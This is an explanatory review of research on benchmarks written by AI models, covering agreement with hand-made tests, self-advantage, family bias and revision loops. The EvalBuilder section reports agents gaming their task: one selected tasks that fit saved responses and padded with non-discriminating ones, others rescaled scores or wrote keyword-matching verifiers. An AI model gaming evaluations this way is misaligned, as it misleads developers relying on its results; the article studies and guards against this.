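The 0.923 is the best result from 13 writers. The median writer reached 0.79 with multiple-choice questions and 0.50 with open-ended ones. Someone who picks the best writer from these figures should expect somewhat lower agreement on new documents. The combined test's result dropped sharply between formats, from 0.907 to 0.610, although Majurski and Matuszek write that their findings are the same for both. Open-ended answers also need a judge, which may add errors.

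GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy correlation was low because its questions were so easy that all the models scored near 100%. Majurski and Matuszek think that some question-writing models include too much detail, which helps the tested model find the answer. A milder example from another question-writing model asks in what year the French navy defended the Fortress of Louisbourg, then adds where the fortress stood and which city's approaches it protected. Length alone isn't a reliable sign of an easy question, though. The generated CondaQA questions averaged about 18 words, against 27 for the human-written ones, and were still easier.

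The easy questions lowered the rank correlation less, because small differences between scores near 100% can still put models in roughly the right order. However, a few wrong answer keys could change that order.

All these tests share their passages with the human questions, which should make agreement easier. Majurski and Matuszek therefore also recreated six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, using open textbooks that had no direct connection to the benchmark's questions. The rank correlation was 0.83 and the accuracy correlation 0.78. They checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found that 111 were well formed and had correct answers.

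This is good evidence that generated questions can separate weak models from strong ones. The 13 models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The researchers say their method isn't yet suitable for the most capable models.

### Models that test each other

In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models took turns writing a hard question with a reference answer. The other seven answered it, and the models then marked one another's answers but not their own. In mathematics, they ranked the answers, giving the best six points and the worst none. In programming, they gave marks out of 100. Five runs produced 40 questions in each subject.

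The mathematics ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with MATH500 and 0.71 with both AIME 2024 and the mathematics section of Chatbot Arena. The programming ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with LiveCodeBench and 0.81 with HumanEval. These figures are imprecise because there were only eight models. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.01 to 0.94 for a correlation of 0.71, and about 0.65 to 0.99 for 0.93.

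The agreement probably doesn't come from copied questions. On average, only 5 to 6% of the five-word sequences in the generated questions also appeared in the benchmarks that Guo and colleagues compared them with. At least three people checked each question and reference answer, and they found none unsolvable or inconsistent. The rankings stayed much the same when the markers didn't see the reference answers.

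The marking may have favoured models from the same developer. The three OpenAI models gave one another's answers an average score of 79.9 and the other models' answers 70.9, but the OpenAI models' answers may have been better. For the two DeepSeek models, the difference was less than one point.

In programming, the format can also favour models that are good at writing questions, because a model that writes a very hard question doesn't have to answer it. Suppose two equally able models would each score 80 on any ordinary question and 40 on a hard question that the first model wrote. The first model averages 80 over its seven questions, while the second, whose seven include the hard one, averages about 74. Having every model answer the same questions would remove this advantage, but models would then answer some questions they had written.

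### Can agents build a cheap substitute?

The experiments in *EvalBuilder* are closer to what developers want to automate. A long agent task can take hours to run, and evaluating one model on a whole set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The researchers therefore had agents write about 50 much cheaper tasks meant to rank ten models in the same order as an expensive benchmark. The reference benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Five agents each built one test for each benchmark, with up to 16 hours per test.

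For each of seven visible models, an agent starts with the reference scores and records of the model's attempts at the reference tasks. It has to write a verifier and new tasks, rather than copy old ones. It sends the tasks to the seven models and runs a fixed program that compares their scores with their reference scores. The agent then looks for pairs of models in the wrong order, tasks on which every model gets the same score, and marks that look wrong. It revises the test and repeats these steps until it submits a version or runs out of time.

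The other three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6) are held out, and the agent can't query them. These were the final pairwise accuracies, where 0.5 is what guessing would average:

| Agent | Terminal-Bench: visible pairs | Pairs with a held-out model | All | SWE-bench: visible pairs | Pairs with a held-out model | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.619 | 0.750 | 0.689 | 0.500 | 0.682 | 0.595 |
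| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.622 | 0.700 | 0.136 | 0.405 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.381 | 0.583 | 0.489 | 0.550 | 0.591 | 0.571 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.524 | 0.417 | 0.467 | 0.550 | 0.682 | 0.619 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.571 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.550 | 0.318 | 0.429 |

Taken together, the ten tests put 232 of 435 model pairs (53%) in the right order. The figure is 56% for visible pairs and 51% for pairs that include a held-out model.

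A generated test could match the hand-made benchmark's scores closely and still rank the models wrongly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's test for SWE-bench had the smallest mean absolute error of the ten, at 3 percentage points, but it put more than half of the pairs of models in the wrong order. Some agents rescaled their scores to match the visible models' reference scores, which brings the scores closer to the benchmark's but adds no information about which model is better.

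### Why the final check uses fresh responses

While it builds the test, an agent keeps the models' responses in a file it can edit, so it might make up responses or keep only the convenient ones. Even an honest agent can choose tasks because one set of responses happened to put the models in the right order. So after the agent submits its test, separate software sends the tasks to all ten models again and marks the new responses with the agent's verifier. All the accuracies in the table come from these new responses.

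DeepSeek-V4-Flash's test for SWE-bench had a visible pairwise accuracy of 0.90 on its saved responses, but 0.55 on fresh responses from the same seven models. The agent had searched a larger pool and chosen nine tasks because their scores on the saved responses lined up well with the reference. The rules required at least 40 tasks, so it added 31 on which all seven models had scored the same, which left the ranking dependent on the original nine.

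Claude Opus 4.7's test for SWE-bench also fell from 0.80 to 0.50, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's test for Terminal-Bench fell from 0.90 to 0.67. These drops can't be due to unfamiliar models, because all of these figures cover only visible models.

Fresh responses don't reveal every fault in a verifier. One task in GPT-5.4's test for Terminal-Bench is to write a function that merges overlapping intervals. The verifier had no rule for this task and gave every non-empty response 0.1, so all ten models tied. GPT-5.4's verifier for SWE-bench mostly looked for keywords, so it gave high marks to responses that contained the right words and a function that did nothing. Claude's verifier for SWE-bench stored earlier judgments under each model's name and could apply them to new responses without checking that these matched the responses it had judged. An evaluator can catch the first two faults by submitting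 a correct answer and a nonsense answer for every task and comparing the marks.

### What 45 pairs can show

Ten models make 45 pairs, of which 21 involve only visible models and 24 include at least one held-out model. On SWE-bench Verified, three pairs tied on the reference and were excluded, leaving 20 pairs in the first group and 22 in the second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 0.700 on the first group (14 correct pairs) to 0.136 on the second (3 correct pairs).

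This is weaker evidence that the agent overfitted to the visible models than it looks, because the pairs aren't independent. A test that moves one model from first place to last gets all nine of that model's pairs wrong. If the reference ranks the three held-out models above all seven visible ones, a random order would get at most 3 of the 21 pairs between the two groups right about 6% of the time. One such result among ten tests wouldn't be very surprising.

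The best result is just as uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7's test for Terminal-Bench ordered 31 of 45 pairs of models correctly, and a random order would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The best of ten random orders would do so more often than not. *EvalBuilder* links the ability to build good benchmarks to coding and research ability, because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had the best results. But each agent had only one run per reference benchmark, and GPT-5.4's test for Terminal-Bench did worse than chance, so the experiment can't reliably rank the agents. In GPT-5.4's SWE-bench run, one of the held-out models had also been answering under the name of a visible one by mistake.

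The experiment shows that none of these agents built a dependable replacement for either benchmark, because a good replacement would have ordered far more than 53% of the pairs correctly.

### Predicting scores from existing tasks

Developers can also save money without writing new tasks, by predicting a model's score on an expensive benchmark from its results on cheaper ones. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) did this for four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. It started with nearly 60,000 short tasks from 19 existing benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, planning and image understanding.

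Their method favours tasks on which models' results correlate with their scores on the agent benchmark, and tasks that capture the main differences among the models across the whole pool. After choosing 100 tasks, it fits a regression that predicts a model's score from its results on them. To test the method, the researchers held out each of 14 models in turn, chose the tasks and fitted the regression using the other 13, and then predicted the missing model's score.

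Pairwise accuracy averaged 84.4% across the four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified it was 78.5%, with a Spearman correlation of 0.67. This is much better than the agents in *EvalBuilder* did on the same benchmark, though the comparison isn't exact. The two studies used different models, Song and colleagues had 13 models to learn from instead of seven, and each of their test pairs contained only one new model.

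The selected tasks can predict programming results without testing programming. SWE-bench Verified contains only text, but 65 of the 100 tasks chosen to predict it involved image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already do the short coding tasks, while the visual ones still separated strong models. If a developer improved only a model's vision, its predicted programming score could still rise.

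Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicted whole benchmark scores instead. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which left more than three-quarters of the table empty. Their method, BenchPress, fills the gaps with a formula that can be written as:

adjusted score = overall level + model effect + benchmark effect + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

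The adjustment puts the benchmarks on a common scale and stretches percentages near 0 and 100. Each model has its own values of u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has its own v₁ and v₂. These terms account for a model doing better on some kinds of benchmark than its general level would suggest. Two terms are enough because benchmark scores overlap so much. In groups of models and benchmarks with no missing scores, two factors explained over 90% of the variation in scores.

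BenchPress's median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points. It put 83.8% of model pairs in the right order, and 92.1% of those whose true scores differed by at least 5 points. To imitate a new release, Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points when they revealed one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These medians include the revealed scores as errors of zero, so part of the improvement comes from revealing more scores rather than from better predictions of the hidden ones.

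They also asked GPT-5.5 to predict a model's scores from those of similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points without the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 points with them. The verifier in *EvalBuilder* also receives the name of the model it is marking, so a badly designed verifier could reproduce a familiar ranking without measuring anything.

### Predictions get worse for stronger models

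Prediction from old results works best when a new model resembles the earlier ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) used 19 benchmarks to test 11 methods that estimate a model's benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark. A random sample of questions combined with a regression beat most of the more elaborate methods. But all the methods became much less accurate for models stronger than those used to fit them, and few did better than averaging the new model's results on a random sample.

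Like ProEval, these methods rely on earlier models' results, so they can miss questions that only a stronger model would solve. A random sample might include some of those questions, and the stronger model's correct answers would then count towards its score.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that consistently beat the plain average, even for stronger models, though usually only modestly. It corrects its predictions using the questions the model attempted, much as human marks can correct a judge's. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on seven datasets. When researchers fitted the methods to weaker models and tested them on the top 30%, the plain average beat every method except Zhang and colleagues', and the confidence intervals for those two overlapped.

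The 14 models in *PACE* were all fairly recent, and leaving one out usually leaves others like it. The 84.4% result may therefore not hold for a model that is clearly stronger than the rest, which is why Song and colleagues recommend updating the set of models regularly.

### Why the results differ so much

Some of these studies report rank correlations and others report pairwise accuracy. The table converts the correlations to pairwise accuracy using a formula that assumes normally distributed scores, so the converted values are approximate.

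| Test | Models | Reported agreement | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues, DROP | 5 | 10 of 10 pairs | 1.00 |
| Gill and colleagues, CondaQA | 5 | 4 of 10 pairs | 0.40 |
| Majurski and Matuszek, best multiple-choice writer | 13 | ρ = 0.92 | about 0.88 |
| Majurski and Matuszek, MMLU-Pro subjects | 13 | ρ = 0.83 | about 0.82 |
| Guo and colleagues, mathematics | 8 | ρ = 0.71 to 0.74 | about 0.76 to 0.77 |
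| Guo and colleagues, programming | 8 | ρ = 0.81 to 0.93 | about 0.81 to 0.89 |
| *EvalBuilder*, ten tests | 10 | 0.405 to 0.689 | 0.53 overall |
| Song and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 14 | 78.5% of pairs | 0.79 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 83.8% of pairs | 0.84 |

The size of the gaps in ability between models probably explains much of this, since small errors can easily reverse the order of models that are close together. Majurski and Matuszek compared small models with much larger ones, while *EvalBuilder* used ten recent models, some of which tied on the reference. Six of the ten tests in *EvalBuilder* also reduced the spread of the scores by more than half, which makes close models harder to separate.

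Generated tests may also agree more closely with hand-made ones when both draw on the same source material. In a sample of 50 generated DROP questions, Gill and colleagues found nine that paraphrased human questions about the same passage. They found none in a sample of 50 from CondaQA, where agreement was much lower. The comparison covered only five models, so this is weak evidence. Majurski and Matuszek also found lower agreement for the MMLU-Pro subjects than for the best test built from shared passages, although different models wrote the two sets of questions.

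The type of task probably matters most for *EvalBuilder*. The other generated tests used short questions to predict results on other short questions. A SWE-bench task also requires a model to find the relevant code in a large project and recover from its own mistakes. A single request for a function tests little of this, and strong models usually succeed at it. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its first 50 tasks for SWE-bench, all seven visible models got full marks on 42 of them. Harder puzzles can separate the models, but not necessarily in the same order as SWE-bench.

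*PACE* shows that short tasks can still help predict results on long ones. Its method could search thousands of tasks with known results and weight each one differently, while the agents had to write new tasks and could learn from only seven models. An agent might do better if it started with existing tasks known to predict the benchmark and wrote new ones only where those were not enough.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that hand-made benchmarks also give contradictory rankings, even when they are meant to measure similar skills. This limits how well any generated test can do. A comparison with random samples of hand-made tasks would help interpret the *EvalBuilder* results. The agents' 52% on SWE-bench Verified would look much less disappointing if 50 random tasks from that benchmark got only 65% of the pairs right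 than if those tasks got 95%.

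## Does it matter which model writes the test?

The choice of model can matter a lot. In Majurski and Matuszek's experiment, the rank correlation with human-written questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.92, depending on which model wrote the test. Some models write more tasks that are faulty or that don't distinguish well between the models being tested. Models also tend to score better on tests they wrote themselves.

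### Comparing six writers

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, gave several models the same instructions for writing tests and compared what they produced. (Perlitz and colleagues use the same name for a different tool, which measures agreement between existing benchmarks.)

The process starts from four hand-made benchmarks, covering computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about what other people believe. Software summarises each one as a "domain card", which lists its topics, typical terms, sample questions and any requirements about language or images. The writing model also gets quotas for topics, question formats, five levels of difficulty and the share of tasks that should target likely mistakes. After each batch, the software counts what is missing and prompts the model for more of it.

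Six models wrote tests in nine versions, which differed in subject, language and use of images. Two more wrote only computer science tests in English. A panel of ten to twelve models then attempted the tasks. Code marked most of the responses, and a judge marked about 22%. Zheng and colleagues dropped tasks that broke the required format, were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, which left 14,893 of 16,669.

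The results form a table with a column for each test writer and a row for each answering model. Each cell holds the model's average score on that writer's tasks. Comparing scores down a column ranks the models on one writer's test, and comparing them across a row can show that a model does unusually well on a particular writer's tasks.

To measure a task's discrimination, Zheng and colleagues correlated the models' results on that task with their scores on the rest of the test. The figure is positive if the stronger models tend to pass the task and negative if the weaker ones do. These are the pooled results for the six main writers:

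| Writer | Broken tasks | Average discrimination | Tasks with negative discrimination | Panel's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 82.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 81.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 80.8% |

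GPT-5 mini looks like the best test writer, but the ranking changes with the subject and language. Qwen3-Next's tests have the lowest discrimination overall but the highest (0.434) for computer science in Chinese. Llama 4 Maverick's share of broken tasks was 6.4% for computer science in English and 23.9% in Chinese. The pooled figures may also leave out many tests, because the task counts listed with them add up to only 5,137. It makes sense to try a model on the intended subject and language before choosing it to write tests.

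Zheng and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to compare each test's ranking of the models with a reference ranking, which could come from either the hand-made benchmark or the combined results of the generated tests. Agreement with the combined results is weaker evidence, since the models writing the tests may all make the same mistakes. The level of agreement varied sharply between versions. In some, the ranking was much the same whichever model wrote the test, but in others it depended on the model.

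### Tests that are hard because they are faulty

A low average score can mean that a test is demanding or that its answer key is wrong. Suppose the model writing a date question fails to account for a leap year in the answer key. Strong models that answer correctly are marked wrong, while a weak model that makes the same mistake is marked right. The question then looks hard but has negative discrimination, meaning that weaker models tend to score higher on it than stronger ones.

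Incorrect answer keys distort results even when they match no model's answers. If two models would score 90% and 60% on a sound test, and a fifth of the keys are wrong, their scores fall to 72% and 48%. The test looks harder, and the gap between the models shrinks from 30 points to 24.

Across the six writers, the share of broken tasks correlated with discrimination at about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests that look hard are hard because of ambiguity or errors. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. With six writers, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.39, and without GPT-5 mini the correlation is only about −0.15. Zheng and colleagues had also removed the broken tasks before measuring discrimination, so any effect would have to come from faults their checks missed.

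Two people reviewed a sample of 146 tasks to test those checks. They flagged five tasks as fatally flawed, but only one of the five was flagged by both reviewers. Neither found a fatal flaw in Doubao's 22 tasks, although the automatic checks had rejected 12.6% of its work. The checks may be too strict, or the reviewers may have missed faults.

### Do good answerers write good tests?

Models that answer well usually write better tests, but there are clear exceptions. Zheng and colleagues combined discrimination, broken tasks and negative discrimination into one measure of how well a model writes tests. Its rank correlation with answering ability was about 0.37. This figure appears to cover only six models, and ordering six models at random would give a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time.

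In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and attempted the other models' problems. The models' published ratings for solving and writing have a rank correlation of about 0.59. Grok 4.20 came seventh at solving and last at writing, while Gemini 3 Flash with little reasoning came last at solving and eighth at writing. However, the writing rating is the average difficulty of a model's problems, which doesn't measure how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones.

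A third experiment, *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), rewarded models for finding an opponent's weaknesses. Ten models played 3,600 rounds. In each round, one model saw how its opponent had done so far and wrote a new question, with an answer and a way to check it. The opponent saw the question only if all three judges, none of them competing, accepted it. The writer gained up to one point if the opponent failed and lost one point if the judges rejected the question.

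The rankings for writing and answering had a correlation of 0.758. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of its questions correctly but ranked last at writing, because the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote. They rejected only 9.7% of those from GPT-5.5, which ranked first at both writing and answering. Some rejected questions came with calculations that contradicted the stated answer. Others were about the output of code but didn't name the version of the language or library. In some cases, the model that wrote the question found a flaw while checking its work but left the question unchanged. No experts systematically audited the judges, so some of the rejections may be mistakes.

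The three correlations may look quite different, but their confidence intervals overlap, and each study defined good writing in its own way.

In *LivingArena*, models that failed one writer's question in a subject were also more likely to fail other writers' questions in that subject, so the failures weren't just products of one writer's style. After a failure, a model failed 31.4% of the same writer's later questions in that subject, compared with 7.1% in subjects without an earlier failure. For questions from other writers, the figures were 18.3% and 3.6%.

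### Tests for conversational agents

Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, assume that stronger models write better tests and use this assumption to check their measures of test quality. The tests are for customer-service agents, which must follow a company's policy while a simulated customer makes requests. For example, a customer might ask to remove a passenger from a booking when the policy doesn't allow it.

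Five models, from GPT-5.4 down to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, wrote 975 tasks set in an airline and a shop. GPT-4o did the last stages of building every task because the weaker models couldn't do them reliably. This probably made the five models' tests more alike.

Three judges then assessed the tests on four measures:

- how well the agent's expected behaviour fits the customer's request
- how well that behaviour follows the policy
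- how many policy rules the customer's requests break per task
- what share of the rules at least three tasks break

Koren and colleagues sorted the models that wrote the tests into three tiers of ability. A test from a higher tier scored above one from a lower tier every time for the airline and 92% of the time on average for the shop. Using this result as evidence that stronger models write better tests would be circular, because the measures and the tiers are each used to support the other. Two of the judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had also written tests.

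Other checks don't depend on the tiers. The score for fitting the request fell steadily as the researchers swapped the expected behaviour between more tasks. One person rated 50 tasks on the first three measures. Kendall's tau between these ratings and the judges' scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, and was highest for the number of broken rules. The 50 tasks came from all five writers, so some of this agreement may only reflect an obvious gap between the best and worst writers.

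The measures also gave low scores to τ³-bench, a hand-made benchmark whose airline tasks scored about the same as the tests from the two smallest Llama models. This is partly because τ³-bench usually records only the outcome an agent should reach, such as whether to approve a cancellation, and the judges took marks off for missing steps. Its customers also broke only 0.38 to 0.60 rules per task, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 in the strongest generated tests. The measures don't involve running any agents, so they don't show which test would rank agents more accurately.

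### Family advantage

A model that writes a test may also favour models from its own developer. Zheng and colleagues define the family advantage as a model's average score on tests written by its own family minus its average score on tests written by other families. They found it was usually modest when they combined the subjects.

For computer science in English, it ranged from +2.6 points for GPT models to −9.1 for Claude. But a family that writes harder tests will seem to be at a disadvantage even if it does as well on them as anyone else. The last column below makes a rough correction by subtracting how much easier or harder the whole panel found each family's tests:

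| Family | Family advantage (points) | After correcting for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −6.1 |

After the correction, every family except Claude is within about a point of zero. Claude's result comes from one model and 243 responses, so it may not hold for other Claude models.

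### Why models do well on their own tests

The advantage is easier to see when a model takes a test it wrote itself. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this self-advantage by dividing the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. It does this for the model's own test and for a hand-made benchmark, then subtracts the second ratio from the first. Suppose a model scores 84% on its own test and 77% on the hand-made one, and the reference models average 70% on both. The ratios are 1.20 and 1.10, so the self-advantage is 0.10.

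Across seven models, the average self-advantage was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Some models may have been trained on the hand-made questions, which would raise their scores on those questions and make their self-advantage look smaller.

Yuan and colleagues tested three possible causes separately:

- Wrong answer keys: the model wrote a new answer key for the hand-made questions. This gave an advantage of 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding.
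- Choice of questions: the model wrote the questions, and o3-mini reworded and answered them in place of a person. The advantage was 0.025 and 0.008.
- Wording: the model only reworded the hand-made questions. The advantage was 0.021 and 0.006.

Wrong answer keys help the model that wrote the test because it tends to make the same mistakes when it answers. They accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The three effects add up to more than the total self-advantage, so they must overlap or partly cancel out when they occur together.

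Even with a correct answer key, a test can favor the model that wrote it if that model keeps only questions it can answer. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six models write questions about what a piece of code would output, and ran the code to get the answers. When the researchers kept only questions that the writer usually got right, four of the models did best on their own questions and a fifth came close. The sixth had no such questions. Some of this advantage comes from the selection itself. If two models each solve a random 60% of the questions, keeping only those that the first one solved raises its score to 100% and leaves the second at about 60%.

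The model that writes the test doesn't have to be the strongest one if the answer key is independent. Gould and colleagues found that questions from four weaker models could separate two stronger ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. The ranking stayed much the same when the stronger models added their own questions.

A model's advantage on tests it wrote is larger when it also judges the responses. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four less widely used languages, translate one another's texts into English and rate the translations. Each model ranked itself first. When a separate scoring program rated the translations, a model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also rated the translations, it gained 0.26 to 0.55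 places.

The models wrote these languages poorly and tended to repeat themselves, and each did better on its own odd texts. The bias was 0.15 places or less for translation from English. It was also close to zero for Gemini and Claude on general chat tasks in English and Korean, but GPT-4.1 still raised its own rank by about 0.2 places.

### Reducing the advantage

Yuan and colleagues tried to remove the self-advantage by having several models share the work of writing the test. The models pooled their lists of topics, reworded one another's questions and corrected their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. In mathematics, these steps lowered the self-advantage only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing tasks written by several models then lowered it to 0.022, and giving more weight to writers whose results agreed with the mixture lowered it to 0.014. The correlation with the hand-made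 benchmark rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

Mixing writers reduces the self-advantage mainly by dilution. When three models write equal shares of the tasks, only a third of the tasks favour any one of them. In a separate comparison, the self-advantage fell from 0.031 with three writers to 0.008 with seven. A mixed test may still slightly favour the writers over models that wrote none of the tasks. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens.

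More varied tasks can also reduce the self-advantage. In the translation experiment, selecting each model's most varied texts instead of its most repetitive ones reduced it from 0.24 places to 0.17 for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and removed it for Claude.

A stricter remedy is to leave a model's own tasks out of its score, as *MathDuels* does. As in Guo and colleagues' programming ranking, a simple average would then favour models that write hard problems. Xu and colleagues avoid this by estimating each model's ability, s, and each problem's difficulty, d, together:

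chance of solving = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability, and about a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty. Failing a very hard problem therefore lowers a model's estimated ability very little, so a model doesn't gain much by avoiding its own hard problems.

This doesn't remove every link between writer and answerer. Several of the 19 entrants are the same model at different reasoning settings, so GPT-5.4 on high still answers problems written by GPT-5.4 on low. GPT-5.4 also acts as the verifier that chooses the correct answer when solvers fail to match the key. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was tried as the verifier instead, the two agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time, and on the answer to 99.4% of the problems both kept. That suggests the choice of verifier has little effect on the ranking.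 To also rule out an advantage on problems written by related models, an evaluator could score each model only on tasks written by other developers' models, provided enough tasks remain to compare them.

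## What happens when tasks are revised until models fail them?

A model usually does slightly better on a test that it wrote itself. An agent can reverse this advantage by revising each task until the model fails it. Developers want this kind of revision because the first tasks a model writes tend to be too easy. But revising tasks this way can also make them ambiguous, wrongly marked, or hard for only one model.

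### The revision loop in AutoSciBench

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSciBench*, used a loop like this to build tests of data analysis in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. A single model does all the work in each run. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one set of 50 tasks in each field, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote another. Each task goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a concept, which states the field, the type of data and the abilities to test. It draws on existing benchmarks and on procedures from published research.
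2. It turns the concept into a recipe, a plan for the data, the answer key and what the question will leave unsaid.
3. It builds the task, including the data files, and computes the answer by running code. The answer has to be a single exact string.
4. It attempts the task three times without the answer key.
5. Acting as the judge, it reads the attempts and decides whether the task has one well-defined answer. Such a task counts as easy if all three attempts succeeded, moderate if some did and hard if none did.
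6. Unless the task is both well defined and hard, the model revises the recipe and builds a new version. After four unsuccessful recipe revisions in a row, it revises the concept.
7. After at most ten rounds, the model writes down what helped and what went wrong. The instructions for later tasks include these lessons.

One task involved gene sequencing. Laboratories often attach a short DNA tag to each molecule before copying it many times. All copies of a molecule carry the same tag, so the number of different tags gives the number of original molecules. In the first version, the tags contained no errors, and counting the different tags gave the right answer. The revised version added reading errors, which also occur in real sequencing.

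Suppose the tag ACGTTA appears 50 times, GGCATC 45 times and ACGTTC twice. ACGTTC is rare and differs from ACGTTA by one letter, so it is probably a misreading, and there were probably only two molecules. In all three attempts at the revised task, the model counted every different tag as a separate molecule, which would give three in this example, and got the wrong answer.

This is a sensible way to make a task harder, because biologists face the same problem. But a rare tag could also belong to a real molecule, so the task is fair only if every reasonable method of correcting the errors gives the same count.

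### Stored lessons and unlucky attempts

Kim and colleagues tested the stored lessons by having Opus 4.8 write materials-science tasks with and without them, starting from the same ten concepts. With the lessons, its success rate on its own tasks fell from 66.7% to 35.0%, and the share of hard tasks rose from 15% to 50%. They ran each version only once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

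The 35.0% probably makes the tasks look harder than they are, because the loop also selects tasks that the model failed by chance. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail three times in a row 12.5% of the time. If it gets ten versions of equal difficulty, the chance that it fails all three attempts on at least one of them is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%, so the loop would label most such tasks hard without having made them any harder.

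The results suggest that this happened. Opus 4.8 scored 62.0% on the finished materials-science benchmark. The figures for the stored lessons seem to cover 40 tasks and leave out the ten shared concepts, since 15% of 50 is not a whole number. With a 35% success rate on those 40 tasks, Opus 4.8 would have scored only 48% overall even if it had solved the other ten. If the finished benchmark contains the same tasks, as seems likely, Opus 4.8 later solved several that it had failed during the loop.

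The loop also costs much more than writing simple questions. Each computational-biology task cost about $58 with Opus 4.8 and $111 with GPT-5.6 Sol, or roughly $2,900 and $5,600 for 50 tasks.

### Comparison with hand-made benchmarks

Kim and colleagues report that average accuracy was lower on their benchmarks than on hand-made ones, by 22.4 points in computational biology and 25.5 points in materials science. These figures cover only the tasks that Opus 4.8 wrote. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, average accuracy was 5.7 points lower in computational biology and 18.1 points lower in materials science.

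These are the scores in computational biology, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | Hand-made | Written by Opus 4.8 | Written by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | 98.0 (1) | 81.0 (1) | 96.0 (1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.0 (2) | 72.7 (2) | 88.7 (2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.7 (3) | 66.9 (3) | 81.2 (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8* | 90.4 (4) | 50.7 (8) | 80.3 (6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 (5) | 61.5 (4) | 86.0 (3) |
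| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0 (6) | 54.4 (7) | 77.7 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.7* | 79.5 (7) | 46.0 (9) | 60.7 (9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5* | 76.0 (8) | 59.3 (5) | 81.3 (4) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra* | 64.0 (9) | 54.7 (6) | 78.5 (7) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5* | 34.0 (10) | 26.7 (10) | 10.7 (10) |

Kim and colleagues give no rank correlation, but one can calculate it from these scores. Spearman's rho with the hand-made benchmark is about 0.76 for both generated benchmarks, and each orders 37 of the 45 pairs of models the same way as the hand-made one. Because there are only ten models, the 95% interval for rho is wide, from about 0.24 to 0.94.

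The two generated benchmarks agree with each other much more closely than with the hand-made one, with a rho of 0.93. The hand-made scores may be the source of the disagreement, because the scores for the models marked with an asterisk come from a leaderboard entry that used a different reasoning effort from the generated tests or didn't state one. These models include Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which both rank higher on the generated tests. Among the four models with matching settings, the tasks by Opus 4.8 produce the same order as the hand-made benchmark, and the tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol change that order only by putting Sol itself below GPT-5.5.

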